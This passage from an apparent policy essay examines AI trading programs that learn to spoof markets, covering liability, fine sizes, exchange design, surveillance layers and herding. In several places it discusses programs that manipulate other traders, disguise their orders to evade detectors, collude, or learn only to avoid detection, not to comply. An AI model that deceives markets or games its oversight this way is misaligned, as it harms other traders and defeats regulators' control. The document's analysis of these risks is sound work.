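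Small investors' agents may be the hardest case for law and market design. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public, Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi all introduced some form of agent trading between late March and late June 2026. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents its customers connect. Members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026), along with five colleagues, complained in a letter to the SEC that the AI firms behind these agents have operated largely outside securities regulation.

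Suppose a customer tells such an agent to make money, and the agent spoofs a thinly traded stock. The customer never asked for spoofing, the broker says supervising the agent isn't its job, and the developer never saw the trade. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and what liability the developer has.

One reply to the liability gap is that firms rarely stay unaware that their programs are spoofing. A program that spoofs successfully leaves a record of large cancelled orders and unusual profits, and somebody at the firm will probably ask how it makes them. If a manager learns that the profits come from spoofing and leaves the program running, prosecutors can argue that the manager intends the next cancellation. But this argument requires that the manager understand why the program cancels its orders. Knowing that it cancels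 nearly all of them is weak evidence of intent, because honest high-frequency traders do that too.

A law that makes liability depend on knowledge also gives firms a reason not to find out what their programs do. Suppose a firm doesn't know whether its trading program has learned to spoof. Spoofing would add $1 million a year to the program's profit, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that the authorities would notice it and seek an $8 million penalty. A thorough investigation would cost the firm $100,000.

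If the penalty requires intent, a firm that doesn't investigate keeps the extra million and is safe from the penalty. If the law punishes the outcome, a spoofing program loses the firm an average of

$$0.2 \times 8 - 1 = 0.6$$

million dollars a year. Investigating is then worthwhile, but only if the firm thinks there is more than a 0.1/0.6, or one in six, chance that the program spoofs. Many firms would guess lower and not look. A duty to test has the advantage that it applies whatever the firm guesses.

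A duty to supervise works in a similar way. The CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise their trading diligently, and it can punish those that don't without proving that anyone intended to manipulate a price. However, many firms that trade only their own money don't have to register.

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he argues that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever the complex model does differently. In his view, the manager can't use the model's departure from a simplified explanation of its behavior as an excuse.

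Hall also suggests using neural networks to find trading signals but putting those signals into more predictable programs, which he understood to be common practice in 2024. A compliance officer could then more easily see what a program does, and the firm would have more difficulty claiming ignorance.

### Liability without intent

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier goes further. He expects AI traders to understand people better than people understand them. If such traders collude, investigators may find neither messages nor a motive they can interpret. He therefore suggests attaching liability to outcomes and making the accused firm prove its innocence. His proposal concerns collusion, but the European definition of manipulation already does something close to this for misleading orders.

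The main objection to this approach is that it would also flag honest firms. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 trading programs spoof, and a test based on outcomes identifies 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the honest programs. It would flag 90 spoofers and 99 honest programs. The owners of those 99 would have to explain a neural network's trades, which they may not understand themselves. Some would presumably stop placing and cancelling large orders, including orders that helped other people trade.

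Flagging some honest firms by mistake is easier to accept if the first penalty is mild. An exchange could order the firm to switch the program off and hand over the program's profits, and keep large fines for firms that knew what was happening or ignored warnings. A firm whose program spoofed unintentionally would then keep none of the profits once the spoofing was detected, and an honest firm flagged by mistake would lose much less than if it were fined.

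Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person to approve trades above a certain size. If approval is rarely required, the program acts unchecked when it matters, and if it is required too often, people approve everything. A person who can't understand a trade will also approve it blindly, which restores liability without giving that person real control. Spoofing poses a more basic problem because a person could approve a strategy like Coscia's, but the individual orders are placed too fast for anyone to review.

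### How large a fine has to be

*Spoofing and price manipulation in order-driven markets* quantifies the deterrent effect of fines. In the model, an investor has five minutes to sell 30 lots of Intel shares. The investor can offer shares at the best ask, sell immediately at the best bid, or display large false bids to make demand look stronger. The expected fine grows with every second the false bids are displayed. The model uses Nasdaq data from October 2017 to estimate how traders respond to the order book, but sets the starting share price at about 100 dollars.

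The table scales the results to lots of 300 shares, for a sale worth about $900,000. Extra profit is the profit above that of an investor who never spoofs, before subtracting the expected fine.

| Expected fine per second | Lots bought through false bids | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 9.6 | $3,639 |
| $8.10 | 4.5 | $2,121 |
| $12.00 | 0 | $0 |

A fine of 12 dollars a second stops the investor from spoofing. A fine two-thirds as large still leaves the investor 58 percent of the extra profit from spoofing. Even a low fine stops the investor from spoofing when only a few shares are left to sell.

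The expected fine of twelve dollars a second is an average over all spoofers, including those who never get caught. A false display that lasts the full five minutes would carry an expected fine of 3,600 dollars. If the authorities catch one such sale in a thousand, the penalty for each one caught has to be 3.6 million dollars, or four times the value of the shares.

The model probably exaggerates how much spoofing can earn, because its other traders always believe the false bids. Without a fine, spoofing raises the average share price by about 52 cents. If traders learned to doubt the order book, a smaller fine would be enough to stop spoofing. But fines can also bring back traders who rely on the book, whom spoofers can then exploit. This is why spoofing ended in the two-population example only when its cost exceeded 10.

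The model uses only the expected fine, so it does not distinguish a likely small fine from an unlikely large one with the same expected value. The two are roughly equal for an investor who calculates the expected fine, but they have very different effects when firms select programs by their past results.

Suppose a spoofing program earns 800,000 dollars a year but faces an expected fine of 1 million dollars a year, so it loses money on average. That expected fine could come from a 50 percent chance each year of a 2 million dollar fine, or from a 1 percent chance each year of a 100 million dollar fine. The program has a 3 percent chance of going five years without a fine in the first case and a 95 percent chance in the second. When fines are rare and large, nearly every firm that ran such a program would therefore see five years of excellent results.

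Frequent, moderate penalties should therefore reduce unintended manipulation more than rare, enormous ones. American enforcement has tended toward the second kind, as in the JPMorgan case, and penalties often come years after the trades.

Delay matters even more for a program that learns from reward, because it won't learn to associate a fine in 2031 with a false bid it placed in 2026, and the firm will probably have replaced it by then. For future fines to influence the program, the firm would have to subtract an estimate of them from its reward during training, much as one of Byrd's guided agents received less reward for suspicious orders. A firm will do this only if it takes the fines seriously.

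### Making false orders harder to profit from

Exchanges can change a program's reward immediately, without investigating anybody's state of mind. In the first section's example, a successful spoof earns 40 dollars, while a false bid that gets filled costs 1,000. If $x$ is the chance of the false bid getting filled, spoofing breaks even when

$$40(1-x) = 1{,}000x$$

which gives $x = 40/1{,}040$, or about 3.8 percent.

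An exchange could raise this chance by making every order stay in the book for a minimum time. A one-second minimum would have kept nearly all of Coscia's large orders in the book longer. But honest market makers would also be unable to cancel their orders when news arrived. They would protect themselves by quoting worse prices or smaller quantities, which could make the market easier to spoof.

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a market maker's quotes affect spoofing. Liquidity is the ease of trading large quantities quickly without moving the price much. The simulation has 12 traders who read the order book, 12 who ignore it, a market maker and a spoofer. The market maker posts eight bids and eight offers around the asset's estimated value. The researchers created nine markets by varying how close these orders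 were to that value and to each other, and ran 40,000 simulations of each.

The spoofer keeps a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid and offers one unit for sale. In one version, it always prices this offer one tick above the estimated value. In another, the researchers searched for the most profitable price, and in a third, a neural network learned to choose the price. The researchers fixed the false bid in advance, so the experiments don't test whether programs discover spoofing.

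All three versions made money in all nine markets, but much less in the liquid ones. In the most liquid market, the best price for the spoofer's offer was only 10 ticks above the estimated value, compared with 140 in the least liquid. In liquid markets, the spoofer mostly made many small sales and behaved much like an ordinary trader.

Liquidity helps partly because the market maker competes with the spoofer. When false bids push the price up, buyers take the market maker's cheaper offers first, so the spoofer must lower its asking price. The market maker's offers also correct the beliefs of traders who read the book. In the earlier example, a buyer raised its bid from 99 to 101 because false bids had cut the estimated chance of trading at 99 to 8/20. If the buyer's records also include 50 offers from the market maker at 99 or less, the estimate rises to 58/70, or 83 percent. The expected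 profit is then 9.11 from bidding 99 and 8.85 from bidding 101, so the buyer goes back to 99.

The spoofer's speed mattered most in liquid markets. When it could update its orders only about every 167 steps instead of every 50, its profit fell by about a quarter in the most liquid market and a tenth in the least liquid. Slowing traders down would therefore help least in illiquid markets, where recent prosecutions suggest spoofing is a particular problem.

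The false bids themselves may not have been profitable in every market. The spoofer's profit includes what it would have earned by selling above the estimated value without them. In the most liquid market, honest selling might account for nearly all of that profit. A comparison with a version of the spoofer that placed no false bids would have settled this.

The market maker also knows the asset's current value, so it doesn't need to learn from other traders' orders. Real market makers do learn from the order book, and in Williams and Skrzypacz's model, spoofers fool the market maker. If spoofing makes real market makers more cautious, it can reduce the liquidity that was supposed to protect everyone else.

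Real spoofers sometimes operate in liquid markets. *Spoofing and price manipulation in order-driven markets* cites a study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange that found more spoofing where trading volume was high. Heavy trading lets a spoofer repeat the trick often, even if each round earns little.

### Hiding part of the order book

If false bids work because other traders can see them, an exchange could counter them by showing less of its order book. In "A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation" (2018), Xintong Wang, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Wellman simulated an exchange that hides the same number of price levels on both sides of the book, starting with the best prices. A spoofer then has to place its false orders further from the best prices for them to be visible, and they mislead other traders less there.

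Hiding prices also deprives honest traders of useful information. The researchers found that the protection outweighed this loss in some markets but not all. They also designed spoofers that placed test orders to try to discover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed what these spoofers gained.

The Korea Exchange reduced spoofing when it stopped publishing the total quantity of waiting orders. This withheld less useful information from traders than hiding the best prices would, because the totals mixed serious orders with ones that had almost no chance of trading.

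Brunnermeier also proposes making public data less detailed, but to make collusion harder. He suggests frequent batch auctions, held at random times, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period and executes them together at one price. These measures make it harder for a trader to see who has stopped colluding and to retaliate quickly.

The simulations by Dou and colleagues support part of this idea, since price triggers stopped working when the programs couldn't see the previous price. But random auction times could make each program's profits noisier, which would strengthen the learning bias. High profits from that bias would then replace high profits from price triggers.

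Batch auctions may also do little against spoofing. If the exchange displays orders before the auction, a false bid can still lead others to bid more, and it won't trade if it is below the final price.

Brunnermeier would also require firms to use different kinds of AI. Judging by the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, this would achieve little if two sizes of the same model counted as different kinds.

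### Can surveillance keep up?

Wang and Wellman adapted a spoofer to evade detectors by disguising its orders as those of a market maker, which made it somewhat less effective. Surveillance can therefore reduce the profits even of spoofers it never catches.

The tax can add to the effect of other measures. If disguise cuts the gain from a successful spoof from 40 dollars to 32, spoofing becomes unprofitable once the false bid has a 3.1 percent chance of being filled, instead of 3.8 percent.

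But surveillance also selects for manipulation that is harder to detect. Suppose crude spoofing programs grow 5 percent a month faster than honest programs, and detectors remove 6 percent of them each month. Disguised spoofing programs grow only 4 percent faster, but detectors remove only 2 percent of them. Relative to honest programs, the number of crude ones changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94, or 0.987, each month, and the number of disguised ones by 1.04 × 0.98, or 1.019. After a few years, nearly all the remaining spoofers would be disguised. Each would probably do less harm than a crude one, but investigators who relied on the old detector would conclude that spoofing had almost disappeared.

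In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose four layers of surveillance. Software beside each trading model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and a second system would check compliance across the firm. Regulators would run their own agents on anonymized data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the whole arrangement. In the paper's case study, spoofing emerges among several trading agents, and the layers isolate the harmful behavior while trading continues.

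The regulators' layer adds the most to what firms can do for themselves. For example, only someone with data from both of Mingran Wang's brokers could have connected his false orders with his genuine ones. The data couldn't be completely anonymous, because it would have to keep some link between accounts with the same owner.

A firm's own checks are faster, but the firm also profits from any manipulation they miss. The checks can also reduce trading volume, as pre-trade checks did for one model in TradeGauntlet. If only some firms install such checks, the others gain an advantage, so it makes sense for an exchange to require them of every firm.

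Hall also suggests training trading programs on the regulator's rule book, citing Anthropic's work training a language model to follow a written set of principles. This could help with agents built on language models, which can process a written rule against false orders. A Q-learning table has no way to process text, so its owner has to express the rule as a penalty subtracted from the reward. Hall adds that firms should test whether a program has learned to comply or only to avoid detection. They should also keep testing, because later training can undo what a program learned about the rules.

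Brunnermeier would allow the release of an AI model or AI-based financial product only if the supervisor already had a more capable model. A better model might find suspicious patterns that today's surveillance misses, but the American spoofing rule requires intent, which the model couldn't establish.

### Herding is a different worry

Financial authorities often discuss manipulation together with herding, in which many programs make the same trades because they use similar models or data. Suppose ten funds react to the same bad news by selling 1,000 shares each, and each sale lowers the price by 10 cents. The price falls by a dollar, though each fund expected a fall of only 10 cents. Such a fall can be dangerous, but all the orders are genuine and the funds hurt themselves by selling at worse prices, whereas a manipulator profits from the false impression it creates.

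Hall's 2024 speech describes two imaginary traders that pose different risks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth. If every firm ends up with a similar Val, they all make the same mistakes at once. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do, and might learn to collude or to make a shock worse because unstable markets are profitable. Penalties for misleading orders would not prevent Val's mistakes. They might apply to Flo, but only if it moves prices by misleading other traders. Hall stressed that he was describing possible future risks and had not seen them in the market.

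By late 2026 the Bank of England was more worried about AI agents in general. In June, deputy governor Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI capabilities seemed to be accelerating and that central banks should prepare for more surprises. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in interacting groups. It linked this difficulty mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on the same technology providers. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a more specific warning about trading from Hall, who said that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

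In the United States, one of the 13 questions in Foster and Sherman's letter covers herding, volatility and market manipulation together. A useful answer would have to separate them. Limits on order size, which the letter also mentions, could make it harder for one customer's agent to display a large false bid, but they would hardly help if a million agents each sold ten shares on the same afternoon.

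The two problems interact. If many agents use the same model, one false signal can mislead all of them, which makes the signal more profitable. A greater variety of models would reduce both problems.

Other remedies may limit the damage from herding among AI traders but make spoofing more profitable. Brunnermeier wants a separate market for slow, simple orders, so that people can keep trading if AI traders malfunction. He doubts that regulators could just switch AI trading off, because algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity. Hall wants a kill switch, but for a single firm's program, which the market could do without much more easily. A separate market would limit the damage from herding, but splitting trade between two markets leaves less liquidity in each. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, spoofers earned the most where liquidity was low. The slow market would need committed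 market makers, or its human traders could become easy targets for spoofing.
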